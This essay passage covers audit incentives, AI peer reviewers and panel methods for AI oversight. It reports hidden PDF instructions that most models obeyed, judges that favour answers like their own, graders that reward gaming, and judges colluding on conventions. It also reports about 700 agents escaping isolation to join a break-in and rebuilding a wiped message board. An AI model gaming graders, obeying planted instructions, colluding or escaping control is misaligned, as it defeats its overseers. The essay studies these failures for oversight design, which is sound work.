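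Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator behaved. It seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but usually did so, or cut off the electricity, when a reading was more than ten times too high. The size of the fall is less certain, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

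### Skill, payment and checks

The auditors' skill cannot explain these results. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations where a central fund paid it than where the factory did. In the small sample with engineers' readings, the difference within firms was less precise and not statistically significant. Still, training would probably have achieved little, because these firms already knew how to measure pollution.

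The researchers introduced the reform's parts as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. An auditor whose work was never checked could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. Even with checks, a factory could still rehire whoever had been lenient unless auditors were randomly assigned. Random checks alone had achieved little at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where the reviewers were lenient.

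The reform cost about \$1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at \$7,300. But they observed it for only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

Defenders of the usual arrangement can reply that a rater with a valuable reputation will stay honest whoever pays. According to Becker and Milbourn, S&P once claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues". Their results partly support this, because issuers paid for all the ratings they studied, and those ratings separated risky companies from safe ones very well where Fitch's share was small. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that Gujarat's auditors could charge more if they were known to be accurate. They accept that reputation should work better in a market with a few large raters, but say recent American experience shows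 that even such a market needs regulation.

The defence assumes that a rater wants a reputation for accuracy. But a rater can also have a reputation for leniency among clients, who decide whom to hire. A factory that has to submit an audit gains nothing from an honest one, so its owner will look for a lenient auditor. A company that sells bonds needs investors to believe its rating, so it has some reason to avoid an agency that nobody trusts. Reputation therefore keeps a paid rater honest mainly when the client needs to convince someone who can go elsewhere and who finds out soon enough which raters were right.

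Making investors pay for ratings would not remove every temptation to inflate them. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, published by Competition Policy International, quotes a claim that accurate ratings have "surprisingly few friends" because investors dislike downgrades of bonds they already own. Investors can also use a published rating without paying for it. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that the US financial reform of 2010 did little to change the practice of issuers paying for ratings, and that the Senate subcommittee wanted the securities regulator to rank agencies by accuracy. Such a ranking would help investors tell good agencies from bad ones, but for mortgage securities it might be almost worthless until house prices fell.

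Gujarat's checks worked because an engineer could measure the same chimney again. A journal that checked its reviewers this way could only ask another reviewer for an opinion. If it paid bonuses for matching that opinion, reviewers would have a reason to guess what their colleagues would say, and a reviewer who noticed a flaw that most people miss would do better to keep quiet about it.

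## AI systems as reviewers of scientific papers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write a review of a paper in minutes. Machine learning conferences have led the way in testing the models, partly because they have too few reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Some organisers have used models to advise reviewers or write extra reviews, and many reviewers have used models without permission.

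### Advice for reviewers at ICLR

A cautious way to use a model is to have it comment on a human review before the paper's authors see it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this at ICLR 2025, with 44,831 reviews. The system suggested how to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that answered a reviewer's questions and flagged rude remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which authors and area chairs never saw. Processing each review cost about 50 cents.

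Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% excludes 3,521 reviews that the researchers had randomly chosen for suggestions but that received none, mostly because they were already good. Counting those as unrevised lowers the figure to 22.4%, still more than double the control group's.

Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the writers of these reviews had adopted most of the suggestions, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that people who assess reviews are influenced by their length. The effect on acceptance decisions is unclear, since the conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the advice group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

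### Machine-written reviews at AAAI

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined the paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It produced all the reviews in less than a day at a cost of under \$1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The AI reviews contained no scores, and AAAI promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) that humans would make every decision.

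In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. But participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Participants' most common written complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

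The survey probably overstates the AI reviews' advantage. Authors gave about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they may judge criticism of their own papers more harshly than other readers do. Authors could also blame a rejection on a human reviewer's low score, whereas the AI reviews gave no scores. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

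Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in published papers. It found 63.9% of them, while a model with a single simple instruction found 42.9%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about significance (45%). The *BMJ*'s reviewers had caught a smaller share of planted errors, but in different papers, so the results are not comparable. A language model created the AAAI errors and a model judged whether each review had caught them, so the errors may be of a kind that models detect easily. The test does not penalize false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would score well.

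An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 should allow a fairer comparison. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, to consult a language model freely or to consult it with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. As of October 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published any results.

### Undeclared use at ICLR

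In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written a review of his ICLR submission and offered a reward to anyone who would check all the conference's reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined 75,800 reviews and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated, according to *Скандал в света на ИИ*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

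Such an estimate can be roughly right for a whole conference even if the software is too unreliable to justify accusing individual reviewers. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, it would overstate the AI share by less than one percentage point, but about 600 reviews would be wrongly flagged. Nobody knows its true error rate on these reviews, because no independent record shows who wrote them. The software also can't show whether a reviewer had read the paper and asked a model only to write up their notes.

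ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the conference treated results from detection software as a reason to look more closely at papers suspected of careless AI use, not as proof.

### ICML's two policies

Before setting its rules for 2026, ICML surveyed 500 past reviewers about the use of language models in reviewing, but only 74 replied. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive policy. ICML therefore adopted both policies. Under the permissive one, reviewers could use a model to explain a paper's concepts, find related work and polish their writing, but not to summarise the paper or judge its strengths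 and weaknesses. Authors could insist that only reviewers under the ban read their paper.

To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told a language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. Each paper's authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and the conference rejected 497 papers because the nominated reviewer had broken the ban. This also penalised the reviewers' co-authors, whether or not they knew about the violation.

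This method is very unlikely to produce false accusations, since the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001 and a person checked every case. But it misses many violations, because it mainly catches reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the form. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model. Even if only a third of the conference's 17,000 reviewers had worked under the ban, the 506 offenders the method caught would be 9% of them. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of respondents reported doing something it prohibited.

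ICML also randomly assigned the policy for some reviewers and papers. Dudík reports that the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores, reviewers' confidence or decisions, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. AI assistance itself may have had a larger effect than the choice of policy. If 60% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the ban used a model, the difference between the two groups would be less than 40% of the effect of using one.

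*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls the enforcement absurd, arguing that an overloaded review system drives people to delegate their work. It predicts that reviewers will simply check for hidden text next year. The prediction is plausible, but the offenders had little excuse, because ICML had not imposed the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

### How consistent are AI reviewers?

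Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, compared AI judges with the human committees in the two NeurIPS experiments, which had disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Four language models compared pairs of papers, and the researchers ranked the papers by each model's choices and accepted the top quarter. Two runs of the same model, or two models from the same developer, generally disagreed less than the human committees. Some pairs of models from different developers also disagreed less than the committees, but others disagreed more than the 37.5% expected if two judges each accepted a quarter of papers at random.

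The study's design helped the models. If Zhao and colleagues made all 20,000 planned comparisons among their roughly 2,700 test papers, each paper's rank depended on about 15 comparisons, while a human committee usually had three or four reviews of each paper. Averaging that many judgements would make human verdicts more consistent too.

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a University of Auckland study, tested repeatability more directly by having models score the same ICLR papers ten times. The steadiest model gave identical scores all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. A model could get roughly that result by giving every paper its usual score 94% of the time, which is much steadier than California's wine judges were with their medals.

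But a model's scores can be repeatable simply because it gives nearly every paper the same one. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), AI judges' ratings of research ideas clustered in the upper middle of a nine-point scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

### What agreement between models can show

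AI models, like human reviewers, may agree because they share preferences unrelated to quality. This is especially likely for models from one developer, which probably share training data and methods. If these models agreed mostly because they recognised good papers, models from different developers should agree almost as closely. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that much of the agreement comes instead from preferences shared within one family of models.

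Some evidence suggests that the models recognise quality. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the papers that models ranked highest were more likely to have been accepted by the conference and to have earned a spotlight or oral presentation. But conference decisions are an unreliable measure of quality, and the papers were all public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and compared their ratings with those of AI judges. The correlation between the two was at most 0.35 on any measure, such as novelty or feasibility. The AI judge with the best correlations correctly identified which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher only 41–55% of the time, partly because it gave many ideas nearly the same score.

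To find out how well people do, Bao and colleagues examined reviews from 46 conferences and found that two human reviewers ranked a pair of papers the same way 61.0% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve and two reviewers' scores correlate at $r$, the expected rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A rate of 61% implies a correlation of 0.34, the same as the average for journals. The AI judges' best correlation with experts therefore looks respectable, but their pairwise choices were clearly less accurate than the human rate. Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' ratings, and it chose correctly 62–69% of the time for biology. This suggests that a model can learn experts' tastes, though judging ideas in one's own field is a different task from reviewing finished papers.

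### Fame, leniency and text written for machines

AI reviewers may also learn to favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites work on this bias. Organisers can remove names from the text, as Zhao and colleagues did, but a model may still identify the authors from a preprint it remembers from training or finds online. The AAAI system read anonymous papers but could search the web.

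Several sources suggest that AI reviewers are too generous. King and Worthington cite research on excessive leniency, and an analyst at Pangram Labs said that the AI-generated ICLR reviews tended to give higher scores, perhaps because models flatter their users. A conference that gave every paper one equally lenient AI review could correct for this by raising its acceptance threshold. Secret use of AI is less fair because only some papers benefit. If one of a paper's four reviewers submits an AI-generated score that is one point too high, the paper's average rises by 0.25, which could decide a borderline case.

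Authors can also write text to influence an AI reviewer. When ICML's organisers tested their own trap, most of the models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time. Those instructions only added harmless phrases, but an author might use hidden instructions to change the verdict. Revisions that look honest can also raise scores. Zhao and colleagues' system rewrote papers without running new experiments, and models gave the new versions higher scores. In 79% of 364 cases, most human readers also preferred the new version, so part of the gain was probably clearer writing. But an author who can run the same reviewer privately can keep rewriting until the score is high enough, without improving the research.

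### The case for AI reviewers

AI reviewers' most obvious advantages are speed and coverage. AAAI needed more than 28,000 people for its 2026 review process, while its AI system reviewed every paper in under a day. Authors' ratings of thoroughness also varied less for AI reviews than for human ones, so an additional AI review could protect authors who get careless human reviewers.

Software can also run checks that reviewers often skip. The Decoder reported that GPTZero, an AI detection company, examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found that reviewers had missed at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 of them. GPTZero was promoting a citation checker, but anyone can verify its claims by looking for the cited works.

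AI is worth using to find errors even if its overall verdicts are unreliable, because a reviewer who learns that a particular step in a proof may be wrong can check that step without trusting the system. False alarms still take time to check, and a long list of trivial objections could distract reviewers from a serious flaw that the system missed. At AAAI, 49.4% of the reviewers and chairs surveyed said the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, while 46.6% said it had found problems that a human would have had difficulty catching.

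King and Worthington compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Because the human reviews were held in such high regard, this result seriously challenges the view that AI should only assist. Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know who had written the reviews rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

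A better-written review does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Researchers could fairly test how well people and AI systems find errors by giving both the same manuscripts with planted flaws and counting false alarms as well as flaws found. They cannot test judgments of importance the same way, because they have no way to put a known amount of importance into a paper. The AAAI survey suggests that AI reviewers are worst at judging importance.

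## Applying panel methods to AI oversight

AI systems also produce expert work, such as research plans and long computer programs, and people or other models have to decide whether to trust it. Developers increasingly use models to grade answers, both to compare AI systems and to train them, because human opinions are slow and expensive to collect. Journals, funders and competitions have several ways to make verdicts more reliable, such as adding judges, hiding names or planting errors for judges to catch. Each method depends on an assumption about the judges, and some of these assumptions fail for models.

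### Judges who make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's score misses the true quality of an answer by an error with variance $s^2$, and that any two judges' errors correlate at $r$. The error in the average of $k$ judges then has variance

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right).$$

Dividing $s^2$ by this variance gives the panel's effective size, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

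$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.6, ten judges are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 1.7. Here $r$ is the correlation between the judges' mistakes, so a researcher needs ground truth to measure it. The correlation between two reviewers' scores is a different measure, because it also rises when both recognise good work.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven developers were worth about two independent judges. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people. Larger panels have done little better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 combinations of models and prompts that judged labels for online shopping. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many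 Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three language tasks. The table gives these results, with Li and colleagues' correlations calculated from their effective panel sizes.

| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective size | Limit for any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
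| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues, three language tasks | 32 | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.3 |

Unanimity among AI judges is much weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine AI judges all agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong about 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

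Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on these tasks, but this comparison is biased in people's favor. The answer key is the human majority's answer, so by definition most people can never make the same mistake. The models' errors correlated at least as strongly on the test of choosing between two answers, where the key did not come from a human majority vote, so the key alone does not explain the errors they share.

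These studies reached different results on whether a panel is worth having. On Kohli's three sets of language questions, the best single judge roughly matched the panel once and clearly beat it twice. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every one of its members. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election-related posts, found that majority votes generally brought models closer to human labels, especially when the models came from different families, though satire remained difficult. The results depend partly on whether the panel is compared with the best judge or the average one. Kohli's judges were correct on 67.5% of the sentence pairs on average, and the panel was correct on 72.0%. Nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key, so for unverifiable work a small panel is still a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a poor one.

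Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli's three most similar pairs each contained judges from two different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

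A developer with an answer key can search directly for judges whose errors overlap less. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. That is one to eleven more correct answers on 1,000 questions. The researchers tried thousands of panels on those same questions, so some of this small gain may be luck.

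Models' errors may become more correlated as the models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models using a measure like kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, and all the tests used questions with short answers, so errors about a research plan could be more or less correlated.

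Human judges of AI output may make the same mistakes as each other too. A model trained on people's ratings may have learned to produce whatever wrongly impresses most people, such as a confident tone. The judges' errors would then be most correlated on the answers that need checking.

### Hiding which model wrote the answer

Hiding an author's name removes favouritism only if the favouritism depends on the name. People may trust an answer more if they know that a famous company's model wrote it, and a developer can easily prevent this by removing the name. Removing the name does not help when a model judge favours an answer because of its content, as can happen because a judge will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

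Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. A weaker model answers 60% correctly. The two are both right on 55% of the questions and give the same wrong answer to 9%, so the judge estimates the weaker model's accuracy at 64%. A stronger model answers 90% correctly, but the judge wrongly rejects its correct answers to 15% of the questions, which leaves 75% on which both are right. If they give the same wrong answer to another 3%, the judge estimates the stronger model's accuracy at 78%.

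Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 others without an answer key. On average, a judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with how closely a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own. The more similar models were often more accurate, which explains some of this correlation, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and a model from another company as 67% correct, although the second model scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

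This evidence is correlational, and the bias should be smaller where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge can test a program by running it, even if it would have written a different one. For answers that nobody can check this way, using an outside model as the judge and hiding the names is not enough.

### Hidden repeats

Blind replicates are hard to arrange with human reviewers but easy with a model, because a developer can repeat the question as often as necessary in new sessions where the model has no memory of the earlier ones.

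Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. When Yorke ran one set-up five times unchanged, two runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of the questions. But eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as the instructions and examples, were not unanimous on 24.3% of the questions. The repeats were run about five months after the main experiment, and the model may have changed in between. Even so, an exact repeat probably makes a model look more consistent than it is. A more demanding test would also change something that should not matter, such as the wording of the instructions.

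Like a human judge, a model can be consistent and still be wrong. All eight of Yorke's set-ups agreed on the label for 908 questions, but for 191 of these (21%) their label differed from the human coders'. The human coders were not necessarily right in those cases, because some questions fit more than one topic. One question about a women's refuge in financial trouble, on which the set-ups disagreed, concerns both crime and social welfare. A careless evaluator could exaggerate a system's accuracy by reporting only the questions on which all the set-ups agreed. In Yorke's experiment, this would have raised the main set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels.

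Asking the same model again is also a poor substitute for a new judge. When Li and colleagues reordered the options in their questions, some of the models' answers changed. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the new answers still resembled the other judges' errors more than random changes would have. Kohli's panel had an effective size of about 2.2 both when the instructions were reworded and when the model's answers were made more random.

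To test whether human judges are consistent, a developer could show them the same answer twice and have a model reword it the second time so that they don't recognise it. But the rewording might improve the answer or introduce a mistake, and a different verdict could then reflect that change rather than inconsistency.

### Planted items with known answers

Planted items test accuracy as well as consistency. They work if the judge can't tell them from real items and if doing well on them predicts doing well on the rest. With AI they take much less work, since a model can insert errors into hundreds of documents, as one did for the AAAI conference's trial, and another can judge them all within hours. A judge that gets 300 planted items right in a row very probably errs on fewer than about 1% of such items. Few human reviewers would have the patience for this test, but a developer could repeat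 it every time a model changed.

A developer can also use planted items to estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items with known answers, so this need not take much work if suitable items exist.

The main difficulty is finding suitable test items. Testers can only plant errors they know how to make, such as a wrong sign in an equation, and a judge that finds every wrong sign may still fail to notice that a research plan is pointless. A capable model might also recognise a planted item and take more care with it, in which case its results would be weak evidence of how well it does its ordinary work.

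### Separate elements and coarse verdicts

Breaking a verdict into elements assumes that the elements cover what matters and that a judge's errors on them are at least partly independent. A model can score fifty elements nearly as easily as one, but a bias toward an answer's style may raise all fifty scores, much as a skating judge may favour a compatriot on every element.

Zhao and colleagues used models to choose the elements as well. One model proposed criteria for judging scientific papers, another scored papers on each criterion, and a regression used the scores to predict how often other researchers would cite the papers. The system kept the best set of criteria, altered it and tried again. The final set predicted citations with 19.6% less error than the next best method.

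Zhao and colleagues then had a model rewrite papers to meet these criteria. The criteria had predicted well for papers whose authors had never seen them, but they may predict much less once authors write to satisfy them.

Coarse verdicts, such as pass or fail, discard small differences in score on the assumption that they carry little information. Whether this improves selection depends on the kind of error the grader makes. Suppose a grader scores 100 answers, and half of the variation in its scores reflects quality while the rest is random noise. The top-scoring answer is then on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical answer. If the grader instead passes the twenty highest-scoring answers and one is drawn at random, that answer is only about 1.0 better, so the fine ranking is worth using. But if one worthless answer gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the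 grader, choosing the top score will always select it, while the random draw will select it one time in twenty.

A coarse verdict still needs a sensible threshold. Yorke tested a rule that would send an answer to a human reviewer if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the set-up. In some set-ups, the score may not have measured confidence in the final answer, because the software could read it from an earlier part of the model's output.

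### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, doubts that peer review is a good pattern for training AI systems to tell the truth where nobody can check it. He argues that because scientists judge each other's work and award status accordingly, ambitious scientists learn what their judges like. Similarly, a grader scores an AI model's answers during training, and the training process changes the model to produce answers that score higher. Hubinger groups debate, in which models argue before a judge, with these because the judge's opinion still determines the reward.

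Hubinger also argues that in many fields, the pressure to please reviewers led scientists to p-hacking, analysing data in many ways and reporting whichever result is statistically significant. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the usual threshold. Each reported test can look sound to a reviewer. He concludes that we should expect something similar from models trained to satisfy a grader.

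Training resembles peer review imperfectly, and the differences mostly strengthen the argument. A scientist receives perhaps a few dozen peer-review decisions in a career and usually has other reasons to be honest, whereas a model may receive an enormous number of grades in training. But a developer can inspect far more of a model's work than a journal sees of a laboratory's, and can replace a grader that is easy to fool.

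The historical claim is plausible but hard to measure. About half of the social science papers that Tyner and colleagues tested failed to replicate, but journals' preference for significant results could explain some of those failures without any p-hacking. Hubinger accepts that peer review works in mathematics, where progress is easy to check, although authors can still exaggerate how interesting a proof is. The history is therefore evidence mainly against peer review in fields where claims are hard to check.

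Hubinger credits most good science to people who care about a problem, work on it for a long time and share what they find. Some people who replied to him agreed that scientific institutions rely on their members' good faith and do little to create it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy those institutions to oversee AI, because a developer can't assume good faith in a model whose honesty is in question.

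A researcher who designs markets for AI systems that do mathematics gave a more hopeful reply. He suggested, though he had not tested the idea, that if experiments could settle even a small share of claims, rewards based on those results might keep judgments of all the other claims honest.

### Why agreement can't be the reward

If a developer could not check any answers, it could reward judges only for agreeing with each other, and judges can agree on any convention. Suppose two judges accept or reject answers, half of which are good. If both judge honestly and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they agree on 68% of the answers. If both accept everything, they agree on 100%. Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, would remove the reward for accepting everything. But the judges could accept only answers with an even number of words. They would still agree every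 time, and kappa would be 1.

Training that rewards models for agreeing with each other would strengthen whatever habits they already share, including mistakes, so they could develop a shared convention without coordinating.

Checking some answers can break the convention, but combining checks with a reward for agreement may be worse than using checks alone. Suppose a judge earns a point for a correct verdict on a checked answer and a point for matching the other judge on an unchecked one. If $c$ is the share of answers checked, two honest judges each earn an average of $0.8c + 0.68(1-c)$ points per answer. Under the even-words convention, they each earn $0.5c + (1-c)$, so honest judges earn more only if $c$ is above about 52%. If the developer gives no points for agreement, honest judges earn more whenever $c$ is above zero.

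*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves a more general result about peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay judges according to how their reports relate to those of other judges. For every general-purpose scheme the paper considers, under conditions it calls very natural, plain spot checks require no more access to ground truth than spot checks combined with peer prediction.

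*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem leaves out effort, the problem that peer prediction could help with. If judging took no effort, even the rarest spot check would be enough to make judges honest, and peer prediction would have nothing to add. In the example, suppose that a judge will read an answer properly only if doing so raises their average score by more than 0.03 points. With spot checks alone, honest work raises that score by $0.3c$, where $c$ is the share of answers checked, so someone must check more than 10% of the answers. A reward for agreement would make the effort worthwhile without any checks if the other judge is already honest, because honest work raises the chance of a match from 50% to 68%. Rewarding agreement can therefore help to keep honest judges working, but it can't make them prefer honesty to a convention that earns more points.

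Anchoring judgment with a few checkable claims also requires that judges can't tell which claims someone might check. Otherwise they could judge those accurately and follow a convention on the rest. This is a serious problem for unverifiable work, because a claim that an experiment could settle often looks quite different from a claim that a theory is important. One reply to Hubinger pointed out that philosophy has neither experiments nor markets to settle its disputes. If peer review is unreliable there too, only good-faith work remains, and that requires an AI system that people already have reason to trust.

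*Can we safely automate alignment research* considers this difficulty for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It describes human reflection as a fairly weak way to evaluate the conceptual parts of that research. It proposes using AI first for the empirical parts, which are easier to check, and directing much of that work toward better evaluation methods.

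## Applying licences, reputation and appeal to AI oversight

Licences, reputation and appeals work on people who will still be around later and have something to lose. An AI model has no livelihood to lose, and its developer can copy, update or replace it.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that punishing an individual AI system would achieve little. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which about 1,200 agents (models that take actions by themselves, such as running programs) were meant to work in isolation. They found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI at one point wiped the agents' message board, and the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A medical board can stop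 a dangerous doctor from treating patients by striking him off, but deleting an agent leaves the model behind it unchanged, so the next copy will probably behave in much the same way.

### Licences for systems that change

Licensing depends on the same person passing the test and doing the work. In 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 model did very well in a public ranking, but the programmer Simon Willison noted that it was not the version Meta released.

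Developers update their models, so a licensing body needs a rule for when an update requires a new test. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes one for AI that American government agencies use. An agency would have to go through a formal process again if an update in effect amended the rule that the system applies. It would also keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. A new Illinois law on AI developers is weaker. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a large developer must explain how it determines when a modified model needs a new review. This gives the developer a large say in when its models are reviewed again.

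Small updates can also add up. Suppose a model needs a new test only if an update changes its answers to more than 5% of a set of questions. Ten updates that each change a random 1% of the answers would not trigger a test, but together they would affect almost 10%. The licensing body can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one that passed a test, rather than the one just before it.

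A test of one AI model covers every identical copy, so a licensing body can run thousands of test cases, compared with the 20 that Canadian doctors faced in their clinical examination. But if it wrongly passes a model that advises every patient, they all get bad advice, whereas wrongly passing one doctor in 100 gives about 1% of patients a bad doctor. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a model that obeys the rules under one kind of oversight may not do so when its tools, incentives or monitoring change.

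Licensing the company may be more practical. A company outlasts its models, and a regulator could stop it from releasing new ones. Such a licence would certify how the company tests and updates its models, but not that any particular model is safe.

### Reputation and public rankings

Reputation has a similar weakness. Törnberg points out that agents can operate under changing identities, which gives them little reason to protect their reputations. He proposes holding the people or organisations that operate them accountable, and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it used. A complaint about one agent would then count against its operator, even if that operator ran a thousand agents under different names.

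A large AI company has a valuable reputation to protect, but its customers may discover faults too late. If the company replaces its model every six months and a serious flaw takes a year to surface, customers learn about the flaw in a model they no longer use. They have to guess whether the company has fixed it.

Public rankings produce verdicts faster. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, adjusted for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

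Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model to see how much luck could matter. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each copy. But a company that can hide its lower scores will publish its highest one. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Bond issuers who shop for the highest rating benefit from the same effect.

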